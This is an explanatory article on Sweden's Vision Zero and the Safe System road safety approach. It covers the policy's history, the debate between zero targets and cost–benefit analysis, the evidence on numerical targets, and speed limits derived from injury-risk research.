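# Vision Zero and Safe System road policy: results across countries

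## What Vision Zero and the Safe System approach are

Vision Zero is a road safety policy whose long-term goal is that no one is killed or seriously injured in road traffic. The Swedish parliament adopted it on 9 October 1997. The Safe System approach is the method for reaching that goal. Those who plan, build and regulate roads and vehicles design them, and set speeds, so that ordinary mistakes do not kill. The Netherlands had set out a similar programme, Sustainable Safety, in 1992. The OECD, the World Bank and the United Nations now recommend the Safe System approach worldwide. It differs from earlier policy mainly in who has to act when people die on the roads.

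### Crashes as driver failures

Car ownership spread quickly through the richer countries in the 1950s and 1960s, and road deaths rose with it. Sweden's road death rate doubled from 84 per million inhabitants in 1950 to 170 in 1965, according to official figures in Belin's *Public Road Safety Policy Change and Its Implementation* (2012). Governments responded with rules for drivers, penalties for breaking them, and publicity. According to *The paradigm shift to Safe System*, part of the World Road Association (PIARC) safety manual, the reasoning at the time was that human error contributed most to crashes, so educating and training road users should solve the problem.

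Swedish officials in the 1930s already regarded road users as the main cause of almost 90% of crashes, and later British and American studies found that road-user behaviour was a sole or contributing factor in 94% and 93%, respectively. Belin calls the thinking behind such counts the accident model. It is a weak guide to prevention, because a driver's lapse may contribute to nearly every crash and still be harder to eliminate than the tree the car hits. Leonard Evans, who compiled the British and American figures, warned that the mix of causes is not the same as the most effective mix of countermeasures, although he also believed that changing behaviour had the greatest potential.

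The competing injury model came mostly from William Haddon, an American epidemiologist. Haddon treated a road injury as damage done by kinetic energy, the energy of a moving body. A person is injured when a crash delivers more energy than the body can absorb. Lowering speeds, or cushioning and redirecting the energy, can therefore prevent deaths even when crashes still happen. Stigson, Krafft and Tingvall used this model in a 2008 analysis of real crashes, cited by Belin, and traced about 63% of deaths mainly to deficiencies in roads and vehicles. Claes Tingvall was not neutral, because he had led the campaign for Vision Zero in Sweden. But the 63% is compatible with the 90%, which measures what set crashes off rather than what made them fatal.

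Road engineers also had a part in the older approach, but they mostly treated "black spots", places where crashes had already clustered. Elvik (2017), in *Can evolutionary theory explain the slow development of knowledge*, doubts that this achieved much. Sites chosen for an unusually high number of crashes tend to improve even without treatment, an effect called regression to the mean, and no evaluation before 1977 allowed for it. The studies with the most thorough controls found no effect of black spot treatment. Sweden had a more preventive programme from 1970, when Gunnarsson and Lindström published design principles known as SCAFT. The principles were to locate activities so as to reduce traffic and crossing points, keep pedestrians and cyclists apart from motor vehicles, and give long-distance and local traffic different roads. The Scandinavian countries wrote these principles into their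 road standards, although there was very little research to show that they worked.

### The Dutch programme and the Swedish decision

Road deaths in the Netherlands had been falling since the 1970s, but by the early 1990s the decline had slowed. Researchers led by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, concluded that blaming and retraining road users would not restore the earlier pace. They took inspiration from the UN's 1987 Brundtland report on sustainable development. SWOV's *Sustainable Safety* describes the result as the first attempt anywhere at a Safe System approach.

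*Nullvisjonen og Safe System* (Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues, 2025), a Norwegian review of the field, describes the three Dutch founding ideas. Functionality means each road has a single purpose: carrying through traffic, distributing traffic within a district, or giving access to homes and shops. Homogeneity means vehicles moving at medium or high speed on the same road should not differ much in speed, direction or mass. A cyclist next to a fast lorry violates this, and so does oncoming traffic on an undivided rural road. Predictability means road users can tell from a road's layout what kind of road it is and how others will behave on it. Demonstration projects followed in 1995 and a national start-up programme in 1997 (Aarts, 2023, *Road Safety Thematic Report*).

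The fullest account of how the Swedish policy began is *Vision Zero*, a chapter that Claes Tingvall wrote from memory and does not present as objective. On 26 January 1995 the infrastructure minister, Ines Uusmann, asked the managers of the Swedish Road Administration what the country's long-term target for road deaths should be. Tingvall, the new director of traffic safety, answered "zero". Uusmann had a background in occupational safety, where an employer may not trade workers' lives for efficiency, and wanted to hear more. That evening, the administration's director general told Tingvall that a safety director who talked about zero could not expect to keep the job for long.

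A study of roundabouts had convinced Tingvall that large reductions in deaths were possible. Compared with a conventional intersection, a roundabout cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90%, but had little or no effect on crashes with only minor injuries. Drivers still collided, but at speeds and angles they survived. Tingvall turned this into a policy with Roger Johansson and Lars Stenborg, and presented it at the annual road safety conference in Tylösand. He hadn't first cleared it with the administration's regional directors, which angered them, but a new director general protected the policy.

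A ministry memorandum, written mainly by Johan Lindberg, brought the ideas into government in 1997, and a bill followed. The state's transport research institute, VTI, objected that the policy would upset the balance between safety and other benefits and so waste public resources. Parliament still approved the bill, by a large majority according to *Origin and Background Vision Zero*, the official history from the road authority, Trafikverket. Tingvall remembers every party being in favour, but Belin's more exact account is that every party voted for it except the Greens, who supported Vision Zero but wanted more specific sub-goals.

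### Sweden's three responsibility rules

Until then Swedish law had placed the duty of care almost entirely on individuals. The Traffic Ordinance required road users to take the care that circumstances demanded, and those who built the roads had no comparable duty. The government found this one-sided. Its new division of responsibility, which Belin and Tillgren, in *Vision Zero. How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts*, reconstruct from the official documents, consisted of three rules:

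1. System designers always have ultimate responsibility for the design, maintenance and use of the road transport system, and therefore for the level of safety in all of it.
2. Road users must follow the traffic rules and show consideration and judgement.
3. If road users fail to do so, through lack of knowledge, acceptance or ability, or if injuries occur or threaten for other reasons, system designers must take further measures to prevent death and serious injury.

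The government used the term "system designers" broadly to include road authorities, vehicle manufacturers and transport companies, as well as the bodies responsible for regulation, driver education, policing, rescue and medical care.

The duty to act again after road users have failed was the controversial part. Tingvall recalls that the sentence stating it was in the draft memorandum on some days and not on others. The word "acceptance" extends the duty to cover people who know a rule and reject it. If drivers habitually speed on a certain road, the road authority has to find some other way to keep the speeding from killing anyone. Many people asked whether citizens would then stop behaving responsibly. A speeding driver still breaks the law, but the designers take on responsibility for preventing future deaths, which is separate from the question of who was guilty of a past one.

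A crash on the E4 motorway near Stockholm in 1995 shows how Vision Zero differs from the older view of road safety. Five young people died when their car, which had probably aquaplaned, hit the concrete foundation of a lamp post. Tingvall focused on the foundation, because some drivers will always lose control in heavy rain, and a block of concrete right beside Sweden's busiest road can make that fatal. His remedy was to stop building such foundations, starting with this one. On the older view, the driver caused the crash by failing to adapt to a wet road, so the remedy is better driving, and the maintenance crew puts up an identical lamp post on an identical foundation. The regional director protested that leaving the post down would mean that the administration blamed itself, and that this would be traumatic for the staff, but the administration eventually gave up the idea of replacing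 it.

### Principles and pillars

Later work, much of it by the International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, condensed the Swedish and Dutch thinking into four principles. People make mistakes, and the traffic system has to tolerate them. The human body can withstand only limited force, and the force of a crash must stay within that limit. Those who design, build, manage and use roads and vehicles share responsibility for safety with the emergency services. And every part of the system needs strengthening, so that when one fails the others still protect people.

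Nævestad and colleagues point out that the principle of strengthening every part was not part of the original Vision Zero. It comes from research on hazardous industries, where engineers call it defence in depth. If a driver falls asleep and drifts towards oncoming traffic, a median barrier can stop the car, a moderate speed limits the energy of the impact, the seat belt and car body absorb much of what remains, and a fast ambulance improves the odds of survival.

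Six pillars divide up the practical work:

- road safety management, meaning a lead agency, targets and monitoring
- safe roads
- safe vehicles
- safe speeds
- safe road users
- post-crash care

The Safe System approach still includes policing and education, mainly under "safe road users", where they support the design measures. Any comparison between "Safe System" and "enforcement" has to account for this overlap.

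In current international usage, Vision Zero refers to the goal and Safe System to the method. A government can adopt one without the other, so an announcement that it has adopted Vision Zero is weak evidence of what it has built. Aarts notes that some Vision Zero policies are mainly political statements or awareness campaigns, which appeal to road users to behave and leave out the responsibility of those who provide the roads. Shi, Methoxha and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond the Vision Zero Slogan*, likewise urge American agencies to move away from blaming victims and to adopt the underlying safety principles. The International Transport Forum published a framework in 2022 that grades each combination of the four principles and six pillars by stage of development, but Nævestad and colleagues find many of its criteria too abstract to apply.

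### How far the designers' duty reaches

Norway adopted the goal in 2001 but narrowed the authorities' duty. Its action plan for 2006–2009 made them responsible for protecting people from the fatal consequences of "unconscious errors", while road users were to avoid deliberate violations. A driver who chooses to speed seems to fall outside that protection, whereas the Swedish rules cover that driver too. Nævestad and colleagues suggest that the reason is practical: Norway has many county roads with little traffic, and it may be unrealistic to rebuild them all so that even deliberate rule-breakers survive. Norway also introduced its vision as part of a larger transport plan, without the inquiries that had preceded the Swedish vote. Some Norwegian bodies disliked the Swedish version. Trygg Trafikk, a road safety organisation, thought it paid too little attention to the road user.

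The Dutch programme also gave responsibility to those who design and run the roads, and aimed to make safety depend as little as possible on individual decisions. But it still relied on the state to educate, inform and, where necessary, control road users. Nævestad and colleagues judge it less radical than Sweden's programme in the responsibility it placed on designers.

Most countries now speak of "shared responsibility" for road safety. Critics say the phrase lets designers avoid responsibility, because an authority can always point to the driver's share, which is the one that courts and fines enforce. Sweden's record gives this criticism considerable support. Belin and Tillgren followed the attempt to write the designers' duty into law from 1997 to 2009. An inquiry in 2000 found that the duty was in principle unregulated, far behind the rules for other modes of transport, and proposed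 a law that was never passed. Another inquiry, in 2006, concluded that responsibility still rested almost entirely on the individual road user. The duty that finally became law applied only to the state's road authorities on the trans-European network, which made up roughly 20% of the national road network but carried 62% of the traffic. The government declined to go further because of the cost and the regulatory burden. The Road Administration, which would have been the largest body affected, had earlier called the cost estimates too vague.

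Belin and Tillgren attribute this outcome to how the burdens and benefits were distributed. A general duty on all designers would have spread both widely. Successive inquiries narrowed the duty to road authorities, so the burdens fell on a few well-organised bodies while the benefits went to millions of unorganised road users. Legislatures seldom pass such proposals. Belin and Tillgren hesitate to call the result a failure, because the state also acted through persuasion, published crash-test ratings and its own car purchases. According to Tingvall, the ratings led car makers to compete on safety, but voluntary self-regulation by taxi, bus and freight companies achieved almost nothing. He now suggests that a legal duty of care may be necessary.

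### The spread to other countries

Vision Zero spread abroad partly through its author, Tingvall, who moved to Monash University in Melbourne in 1998. He presented it to the head of VicRoads, Victoria's state road authority, who hated it. Eric Howard, the authority's safety director, or someone on his staff, came up with "Safe System" as a less provocative name for the same thing. Norway adopted Vision Zero in 2001, and New Zealand also took up the ideas. The OECD and its transport forum, the World Bank and the World Health Organization began recommending the approach during the 2000s. The UN made it central to its Decade of Action for Road Safety, 2011–2020, and to the second decade, which runs to 2030. The General Assembly set a target of halving road deaths and injuries in the second decade.

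### Measures of risk

Researchers use three main measures to judge whether such policies worked. One is deaths per million people, which measures how much road traffic harms a population's health. It is easy to calculate and compare, but it rises when people drive more, even if every kilometre is as safe as before.

Deaths per distance travelled, usually per billion vehicle-kilometres, corrects for this and better reflects how dangerous the roads themselves are. In Norway, for example, fatal crashes fell by 71% between 2000 and 2020 while traffic grew by 35%, according to Nævestad and colleagues, so fatal crashes per kilometre driven fell by about 79%. However, vehicle-kilometres do not include walking, and the measure does not capture lives saved by reducing the amount of driving.

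The third measure is the number of people killed or seriously injured. It is the closest match to the goal Sweden adopted, and because the numbers are larger, it varies less from year to year in a small country or a single city. But countries define and record serious injuries differently, so it is better for tracking one country over time than for ranking several.

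## Choosing between a zero target and cost–benefit analysis

A government that wants fewer road deaths has to decide what counts as doing enough. It can aim for zero and treat any remaining deaths as a reason to do more. Or it can use cost–benefit analysis, putting a money value on each death prevented and funding safety measures as long as their benefits exceed their costs. Sweden chose zero in 1997, when cost–benefit thinking strongly influenced road safety work.

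### The Swedish premise

Tingvall and his Monash colleague Narelle Haworth set out the ethical case in a paper for a 1999 Melbourne conference. They start from the premise that death and serious injury on the roads can never be ethically acceptable, and derive a rule for system designers that life and health "can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society".

The rule matters most for speed. Transport planners usually weigh the time that drivers save against the harm that faster traffic does. Tingvall and Haworth put safety first. The authority works out the highest speed at which a foreseeable crash would not cause lasting harm, given the road and its vehicles, and traffic may go no faster. A society that wants higher speeds has to pay for safer roads and cars. The rule covers only deaths and injuries from which the victim does not recover within a certain time, so it excludes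 vehicle damage and most minor injuries. Tingvall and Haworth intended zero to describe the finished system, with governments setting dated interim targets along the way. Several cities later set a date for reaching zero and missed it.

Trafikverket, the Swedish road authority, argues in *This is Vision Zero* that roads should meet the standard taken for granted in workplaces and in rail, sea and air transport, where accidents should kill no one. Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and transport safety policy*, rejects the comparison because most drivers are not at work. She places driving closer to skiing or swimming, where people knowingly accept some danger and few call for regulation. Her comparison is not very convincing, because a pedestrian does not choose the speed of the car that hits her, and many people have no safer way of getting to work. Elvebakk's other objection is harder to answer.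 She sees little difference between wanting to reduce serious crashes as far as possible and wanting to eradicate them, since either way a government can only do its best. If so, the dispute is about how much counts as a government's best, and cost–benefit analysis gives a definite answer to that question.

### Putting a price on a prevented death

Cost–benefit analysts estimate what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not what a particular person's life is worth. Suppose 100,000 residents would each pay €30 a year for a measure that lowers their yearly risk of dying on the road by 1 in 100,000. The measure prevents one death a year on average, and the residents together would pay €3 million for it. Analysts call this sum the value of a statistical life. They add the other benefits, such as injuries avoided and time saved, and recommend the measure if the total exceeds the cost.

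The Swedish objection to cost–benefit analysis is that it weighs deaths against travel time. For example, a higher speed limit that saves two minutes for each of 50,000 drivers a day saves about 600,000 hours a year, worth roughly €9 million at €15 an hour. If the higher limit also causes two more deaths a year, valued at €3 million each, the analyst subtracts €6 million and, leaving other effects aside, approves it. The Swedish rule would not allow the higher limit, however much the time is worth.

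Cost–benefit analysis can still justify ambitious policy, and a government that followed it strictly would have been much more ambitious than Norway's was. Elvik (1999) compared five strategies for Norway and found that continuing as before would bring no improvement. Adopting the measures whose benefits exceeded their costs could prevent about 180 deaths a year, when Norway had around 300. Norway could also have reduced deaths without spending more.

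### A worked example

An invented country has €100 million to spend on road safety, and its engineers propose three measures.

| Measure | Full cost | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised pedestrian crossings in towns | €20 million | 20 | €1 million |
| Roundabouts at rural junctions | €40 million | 20 | €2 million |
| Median barriers on all undivided main roads | €100 million | 25 | €4 million |

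If the government ranks the measures by cost per death prevented, it buys all the crossings and roundabouts for €60 million and prevents 40 deaths. The remaining €40 million pays for 40% of the barriers, which would prevent another 10 deaths at the average rate, for a total of 50. If the government aims to eliminate head-on deaths on main roads, it spends the full €100 million on barriers and prevents 25 deaths, 25 fewer than the same money could have prevented. The real gap would probably be wider, because engineers following the ranking would put the first barriers on the busiest roads, where they save the most lives.

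This is a good reason not to choose measures for the satisfaction of eliminating one kind of crash. It is a weaker argument against Vision Zero, which covers all deaths and does not require a government to eliminate one crash type before starting on the next. Tingvall wrote in 1997 that a chance to save life must always be taken, unless a more cost-effective action would produce the same safety benefit. The two approaches can therefore lead a government to fund measures in the same order.

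The two approaches differ on when to stop. A government that only ranks projects funds them until the budget runs out, but a full cost–benefit analysis also has a cut-off. If preventing a death is valued at €3 million, the analyst rejects the barriers because they cost €4 million per death prevented, even though €40 million is left over, and the government spends that money on something else. The 25 head-on deaths continue, and the analyst considers that the right outcome. A government aiming for zero treats those deaths as an unsolved problem and asks for more money or a cheaper barrier. If engineers then halve the price, the barriers cost €2 million per death prevented and pass the cost–benefit test as well. A standing goal of zero gives engineers a reason to design a cheaper barrier, which an analyst can't approve until it has been designed.

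### Whether aiming at zero could cost lives

Elvik also attacks the goal itself in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999). He interprets the elimination of traffic deaths as one application of a general principle that society should minimise mortality, then argues that this principle leads to an unacceptable conclusion. In a thought experiment called the "survival lottery", the state kills healthy people chosen at random and uses their organs to save a larger number of patients. As long as organs for transplant are scarce, such a lottery could reduce total deaths.

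The Swedish premise forbids society to give up some people's lives for the benefit of others, which the lottery would do. The lottery is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that fewer deaths always justify the means, but the premise does not have to be read as making that claim.

That reply does not answer Elvik's economic argument, which compares lives with lives. He argues that eliminating one cause of death may be so expensive that too little money remains for controlling other causes, and total mortality rises. The argument relies on the observation that richer people, and people in richer societies, tend to live longer. If safety measures cost more than they return, incomes fall, and some people die who would otherwise have lived.

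Safety spending saves lives overall only if preventing one road death costs less than the loss of income that leads to one extra death elsewhere. Suppose that loss is €10 million. Spending €100 million on the barriers in the example then prevents 25 deaths and causes 10, for a net saving of 15 lives. But if the country later rebuilds its quietest rural roads at €50 million per death prevented, another €100 million prevents 2 deaths and causes 10. Elvik's argument therefore applies to the last, most expensive steps towards zero, not to most of an ordinary safety programme.

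Critics of this reasoning reply that nobody knows L. Spending on safety also creates business for someone, so its cost is not the same as a fall in national income. And people in rich countries live longer for complicated reasons, including how equally income is distributed. These are good reasons to distrust any particular figure, but a limited budget poses a simpler problem that doesn't depend on how income affects mortality. If a government takes €50 million from a health programme that saves a life for every €1 million, and spends it on a rural road where it saves one life, 49 more people die.

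Whether the money would really come from the health programme is an empirical question. Swedish practice shows little sign of unlimited safety spending. The government refused to extend the designers' legal duty, partly because of the cost. Ten county transport plans for 2014–2025 mostly justified their measures by better access and seldom by safety. Elvik identified a real limit to pursuing zero literally, but Sweden seems to have stayed well within it.

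### Whether an unreachable goal can be rational

A more common complaint is that zero is impossible, and that it makes no sense to pursue the impossible. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?*, answer with a general theory of goals that Edvardsson and Hansson had developed earlier. People set goals in order to bring something about, so a goal is rational if setting it helps to do that. To help, it needs four properties:

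- It is precise, so that people know what to aim for.
- It is possible to evaluate, so that they can tell how far they have come.
- It is approachable, meaning that they can get closer to it, even if they never arrive.
- It motivates people to act.

They conclude that Vision Zero is not irrational by these criteria. They also compare it with workplace safety, where everyone knows that employers and regulators compromise over cost, yet governments rarely if ever tell a safety agency to find the economically optimal number of fatal accidents. A government that sets the goal first can treat each later compromise as temporary. If it starts from cost–benefit analysis instead, the compromise is built into the goal, and the government has no reason to revisit it until prices or values change.

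A year earlier, in *Rational policy goals*, Rosencrantz (2006) had examined each of the four properties and found weaknesses. Vision Zero is precise about direction and end point, but it has no deadline, so it can never be too late to achieve it. Sweden had added a target of halving deaths from 540 to 270 between 1997 and 2007, but there were still 440 in 2005. Rosencrantz saw a danger of stagnation, because a government that misses such a target can adopt an easier one without contradicting Vision Zero.

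Progress toward Vision Zero is difficult to evaluate because the goal covers both deaths and serious injuries. Deaths in Sweden had fallen since 1997, but serious injuries were at about their 1997 level after being considerably higher for a long time. Whether Sweden had come closer to zero depended on how many serious injuries count as much as one death, which Vision Zero does not specify. Rosencrantz mentions willingness to pay and quality-adjusted life years as ways to compare them, but both come from the economic analysis that Vision Zero was supposed to replace.

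He found approachability the least troublesome property, since there are always ways to make roads safer. Liberty and justice are goals of the same kind, because no country will ever fully achieve them, but people can tell when a country is getting closer.

Rosencrantz did not settle whether a zero target motivates people. Psychologists have found that people work harder for specific and difficult goals, provided they are committed and able to make progress, but that a goal too far out of reach discourages them. When the research institute VTI interviewed 20 municipal politicians for a 2005 report, most thought Vision Zero important but unrealistic. A few considered it meaningless to have a vision that nobody could achieve, while others said it was still the only morally acceptable goal.

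The philosophers' defence refutes the claim that a goal is irrational simply because it is out of reach, but it does not show that zero is the better choice. A government could instead promise to prevent every road death that it can prevent for less than €3 million. That goal would also be precise, approachable and possible to evaluate, though it would probably inspire fewer people. If so, the practical case for zero rests mainly on its power to motivate, which is the property with the least evidence.

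### Interim targets, indicators and yearly review

The zero target has no deadline, so Sweden sets interim targets. *Setting quantified road safety targets*, a study of 23 Swedish policy documents, concluded that all of the country's targets were achievable in theory, but those adopted in 1996 and 1998 were unrealistic. Political leaders may have set unrealistic targets deliberately, to get the responsible bodies to do more than they otherwise would have.

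Sweden missed its 2007 target and changed its system for managing road safety. In June 2006, the government had already asked for new interim targets and an independent assessment of the work so far, according to the Swedish Road Administration's *Management by objectives* (2008). Researchers from Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, including Elvik, reviewed the administration's new model. *A new Objective for Road Safety in Sweden* (Sørensen, Elvik and colleagues, 2007) identifies the model's main elements as regular follow-ups, commitment from the participants and management by objectives. The administration delivered its proposal in April 2008, and Sweden then set limits for 2020 of 220 deaths and 4,100 serious injuries.

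The new system also has targets for safety performance indicators, which are measured conditions known to affect deaths. The organisations involved review the results at a public conference every year. The indicators are needed because a small country's death count is a noisy measure. If a country can expect 270 deaths a year and they occur independently, chance alone will typically move the count about 16 up or down, and the difference between two successive years will typically be about 23. A 9% fall from one year to the next may therefore be due to chance. The share of traffic that keeps to the speed limit is based on many more observations, so it can reveal a problem before the death count does. Particular bodies can also change that share, whereas no single agency controls the number of deaths.

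A typical set of indicators appears in WSP's *Effectiveness of Targets for Road Safety* (2020), a report that the engineering consultancy WSP prepared for the British transport ministry. The ten indicators, which other researchers had proposed for the European Union, include:

- the share of traffic on roads with at least three stars for safety
- the share of traffic within the speed limit
- the share of new cars with five stars in crash tests
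- seat-belt and helmet use
- the share of drivers who are sober
- the share of seriously injured people who can get medical help within 15 minutes

A list of indicators can draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. Only one of the ten indicators, the one on helmets, deals with cyclists, and WSP recommends adding others for cyclists and pedestrians. Targets can also encourage evasion. When the English health service rewarded managers for meeting targets and punished them for missing them, some managers had reason not to exceed a target, because a good result would lead to a harder target the following year. Sweden attaches no rewards or penalties to its road safety targets, so agencies have less reason to evade them, but an agency that falls behind faces public embarrassment at most.

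WSP describes two methods for deciding how ambitious an interim target should be. In the top-down method, politicians choose a figure first, as the European Union did when it aimed to halve deaths between 2010 and 2020 without detailed analysis of which measures would achieve it. In the bottom-up method, analysts estimate how many deaths each available measure would prevent and what it would cost, then add up the results. WSP recommends combining them, so that politicians set the target and analysts adjust the list of measures until the expected reduction in deaths matches it. A country can then keep zero as its goal and still use cost–benefit analysis to plan the next ten years.

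### Whether numerical targets speed the fall in deaths

Any government can set a numerical target with a deadline, whether or not it believes in aiming for zero. Wong, Sze and colleagues (2006), in *Association between setting quantified road safety targets and road fatality reduction*, studied 14 countries that set targets between 1981 and 1999. They compared the change in road deaths after each target was set with the change over the same years in a group of countries without one.

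Suppose deaths in a country with a target fall from 3,000 in the three years before the target to 2,400 in the three years after, while deaths in the comparison group fall by 10%. Without the target, the country could have expected 2,700 deaths. It had 11% fewer than that, and the researchers associate the difference with the target. Wong and colleagues pooled their estimates, which according to WSP covered nine countries, and found an average reduction of 17.4%.

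Five years later, Allsop, Sze and Wong (2011), in *An update on the association between setting quantified road safety targets*, corrected an error in the test that decided which countries qualified for a comparison group, and the estimate fell to 10.4%. They thought the main message still held, and a 10% reduction would be worth having. But about two-fifths of the apparent effect disappeared because the comparison countries changed, so the result depends heavily on which countries are used for comparison. An older study by Elvik, which WSP also summarises, covered 15 countries between 1965 and 1999 and found a smaller effect: countries with targets did 5.6% better over an average of seven and a half years, or less than 1% a year. The difference was statistically significant only when he combined many countries and years.

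These studies cannot separate the effect of a target from the effect of having a government that cares about road deaths. Such a government is more likely to adopt a target, and also more likely to pay for barriers, lower speed limits and test more drivers for alcohol. Deaths might have fallen just as fast if it had done all this without a target. Wong and Sze (2010), in *Is the effect of quantified road safety targets sustainable?*, accept that targets may not themselves be responsible for the reduction, and regard them as a measure of the authorities' commitment. Regression to the mean could also exaggerate the effect. If a run of unusually bad years prompts a government to act, deaths will probably fall afterwards in any case, and the comparison group does not correct for this.

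More recent figures have the same weakness. WSP found that deaths fell by 23% after 2010 in countries with targets and by 12% in countries without, although the two groups had performed similarly before. But the group without targets included only four countries, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and Switzerland. Switzerland had one of the largest reductions in either group, and it had also lowered alcohol limits for new and professional drivers, raised penalties for serious speeding and treated dangerous sites.

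The British case is more suggestive, because the country set targets and then dropped them. Deaths fell by 43% in the decade to 2010. In 2011 a new government replaced the national targets with forecasts and concentrated on enforcement powers and driver education. By 2019 deaths had risen by 1%, according to provisional figures. However, people drove less during a recession in the earlier period, and traffic grew again from 2014. The new government also brought a different strategy, so dropping the targets was only one of several changes. WSP concludes that nobody can say whether targets alone have any effect.

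Two studies provide some evidence on how ambitious a target should be. In a 1993 study of Norwegian counties, using data from 1982 to 1989, Elvik found that counties with numerical targets reduced their accident rates more than those with only verbal ones, and that counties with highly ambitious numerical targets did best. In *The Likelihood of Achieving Quantified Road Safety Targets*, Sze, Wong and Lee examined whether 29 countries met 55 targets. Targets that required deaths to fall by at least 4.5% a year had about one-ninth the odds of being met that easier ones had. For example, if an easier target had a 70% chance, a harder one would have about 20%. Halving deaths in ten years, as Sweden planned in 1997, requires a fall of 6.7% a year.

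The two findings are compatible because a country can miss an ambitious target and still reduce road deaths by a larger percentage than a country that meets a modest one. For example, a 40% cut misses a target of 50%, while a 12% cut meets a target of 10%.

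## Setting speed limits by what the human body survives

A road authority can change a speed limit without rebuilding anything, so the limit is usually the first thing it can adjust. Vision Zero requires the limit to stay below the speed at which a foreseeable crash would cause lasting harm. This works only if researchers can identify that speed and drivers slow down when the limit is lowered.

### Energy and stopping distance

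A car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 1,500 kg car has about 52 kilojoules at 30 km/h and 145 kilojoules at 50 km/h, so raising the speed by two-thirds nearly triples the energy.

The International Transport Forum's *Speed and Crash Risk* (2018) explains that how badly a person is hurt depends on how much and how abruptly the body's speed changes. Seat belts, airbags and the crumpling front of a car spread the change over a slightly longer time, which lowers the force. When a light car and a heavy one collide, the light one changes speed more, and its occupants are usually hurt more badly. Even a small car weighs about ten times as much as a pedestrian, so a pedestrian it hits goes almost instantly from walking pace to roughly the speed of the car.

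Speed also affects whether a crash happens at all. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 13 metres ahead of a car, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7.8 m/s². At 30 km/h the car travels 8.3 metres before braking starts. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which adds another 4.5 metres, so the car stops after about 12.8 metres, just short of the pedestrian. At 50 km/h the car travels 13.9 metres during the reaction time, so it hits the pedestrian at full speed. At 40 km/h the driver has 1.9 metres left to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

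### The original limits

In their 1999 paper, Tingvall and Haworth proposed a maximum speed for each kind of crash that a road allows.

| Crash that can happen | Maximum travel speed |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| A car hits the side of another car | 50 km/h |
| Two cars meet head-on | 70 km/h |
| Neither a side impact nor a head-on crash | 100 km/h or more |

Later guidance applies the 30 km/h limit to cyclists as well. The figures assume that vehicles have the best available design and that everyone wears a seat belt. They refer to actual travel speeds, so a 30 km/h sign that drivers ignore does not meet the standard. To allow faster traffic, an authority has to, for example, separate pedestrians from cars or put a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Tingvall and Haworth gave no injury data for their thresholds, but the thresholds can be tested against later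 research.

### Pedestrians at 30 km/h

Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, pooled 20 studies. Fifteen of them examined deaths, among 36,138 pedestrians struck by the front of a vehicle. The odds of death rose by 11% for each extra km/h of impact speed. The risk of death was about 5% at 30 km/h, 13% at 40 km/h and 29% at 50 km/h, and it reached 50% at 59 km/h.

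These percentages may be too high. Many older studies used samples with too many deaths and estimated an 80–90% risk of death at 60 km/h. A 2011 review by Rosén and colleagues that took account of this problem estimated about 20%. Hussain and colleagues found nearly the same increase in odds per km/h in studies that corrected for sampling as in those that did not. But oversampling deaths mainly raises the whole risk curve and has little effect on how steeply the odds rise, so this check can't show whether 5% is right. Hussain and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. The comparison between speeds is more reliable. The International Transport Forum cites research in which a pedestrian was four to five times as likely to die at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h.

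A limit of 30 km/h therefore prevents most pedestrian deaths, but the Swedish goal also covers serious injuries. An earlier review, which relied partly on theoretical curves, put the median impact speed for pedestrians with injuries classed as serious at 31 km/h, so 30 km/h is too high an impact speed for a goal of zero serious injuries. It is easier to defend as a travel speed, because drivers often brake before they hit anyone, and some stop in time.

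### Car occupants at 50 and 70 km/h

For people in cars, the usual comparison is with Doecke and colleagues (2020), who used American crash data and found a 10% risk of serious or worse injury at 53 km/h in head-on crashes and 71 km/h in side impacts. They defined head-on speed as half the speed at which the two cars approach each other, so two cars each travelling at 70 km/h crash at 70 km/h on this measure. The original head-on limit looks too high because it is well above the 10% risk speed for head-on crashes, while the side-impact limit of 50 km/h looks cautious because it is well below the speed for side impacts.

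More recent work complicates the head-on result. *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads* (Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,235 belted front-seat occupants of modern or well-rated cars in German crashes. It estimated that the risk of serious injury reaches 10% at 75 km/h in head-on crashes, with a plausible range of 65 to 90 km/h, and at 70 to 75 km/h in side impacts. The German database includes only crashes with at least one suspected injury, so the researchers added an estimate of the crashes in which nobody was hurt. Without that addition, the head-on figure was 120 km/h. Because the figure depends so heavily on one estimate, it is weak evidence that 70 km/h is safe. Three of the four authors work for the research arm of Autoliv, which makes seat belts and airbags.

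The choice of 10% matters even more because, as Lubbe and colleagues agree, a policy aiming for zero needs a risk much closer to zero. Their curves show a 10% risk of at least moderate injury at 25 km/h in head-on crashes, and at 45 km/h when a car is hit on the side where the injured person sits. If moderate injuries with lasting effects count, the 50 km/h limit for side impacts is about right or slightly high. In another American study, which used travel speed, the risk of serious injury in head-on crashes reached 1% at 17 km/h. No country will set a limit of 17 km/h on its main roads, so a speed limit alone cannot bring the risk on an undivided main road close to zero.

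Sweden now lowers 90 km/h roads to 80 where cars can meet head-on, although the original figure for such roads was lower. The argument for 80 is that automatic emergency braking will slow a car to 60 km/h before impact, a speed at which a modern car can protect its occupants. Older cars without automatic braking do not get this reduction. Lubbe and colleagues support 80 km/h on most roads for similar reasons, and 60 at intersections, where they do not expect the braking system to help. A 2023 study by Rizzi and colleagues suggested 50 km/h where heavy vehicles mix with cars.

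### From mean speed to deaths

Injury thresholds describe a single crash. To predict how a new limit will affect a country's death toll, researchers need to know how deaths vary with the average speed of traffic. The Swedish researcher Nilsson proposed a formula in 1982, after studying rural roads whose limits had changed between 110 and 90 km/h. In his power model,

deaths after = deaths before × (new mean speed ÷ old mean speed)ⁿ

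Nilsson set the exponent n at 2 for all injury crashes, 3 for serious ones and 4 for fatal ones. The exponent rises with severity because faster traffic has more crashes and each crash does more harm. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) used studies with data from after 2000 and estimated exponents of 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes.

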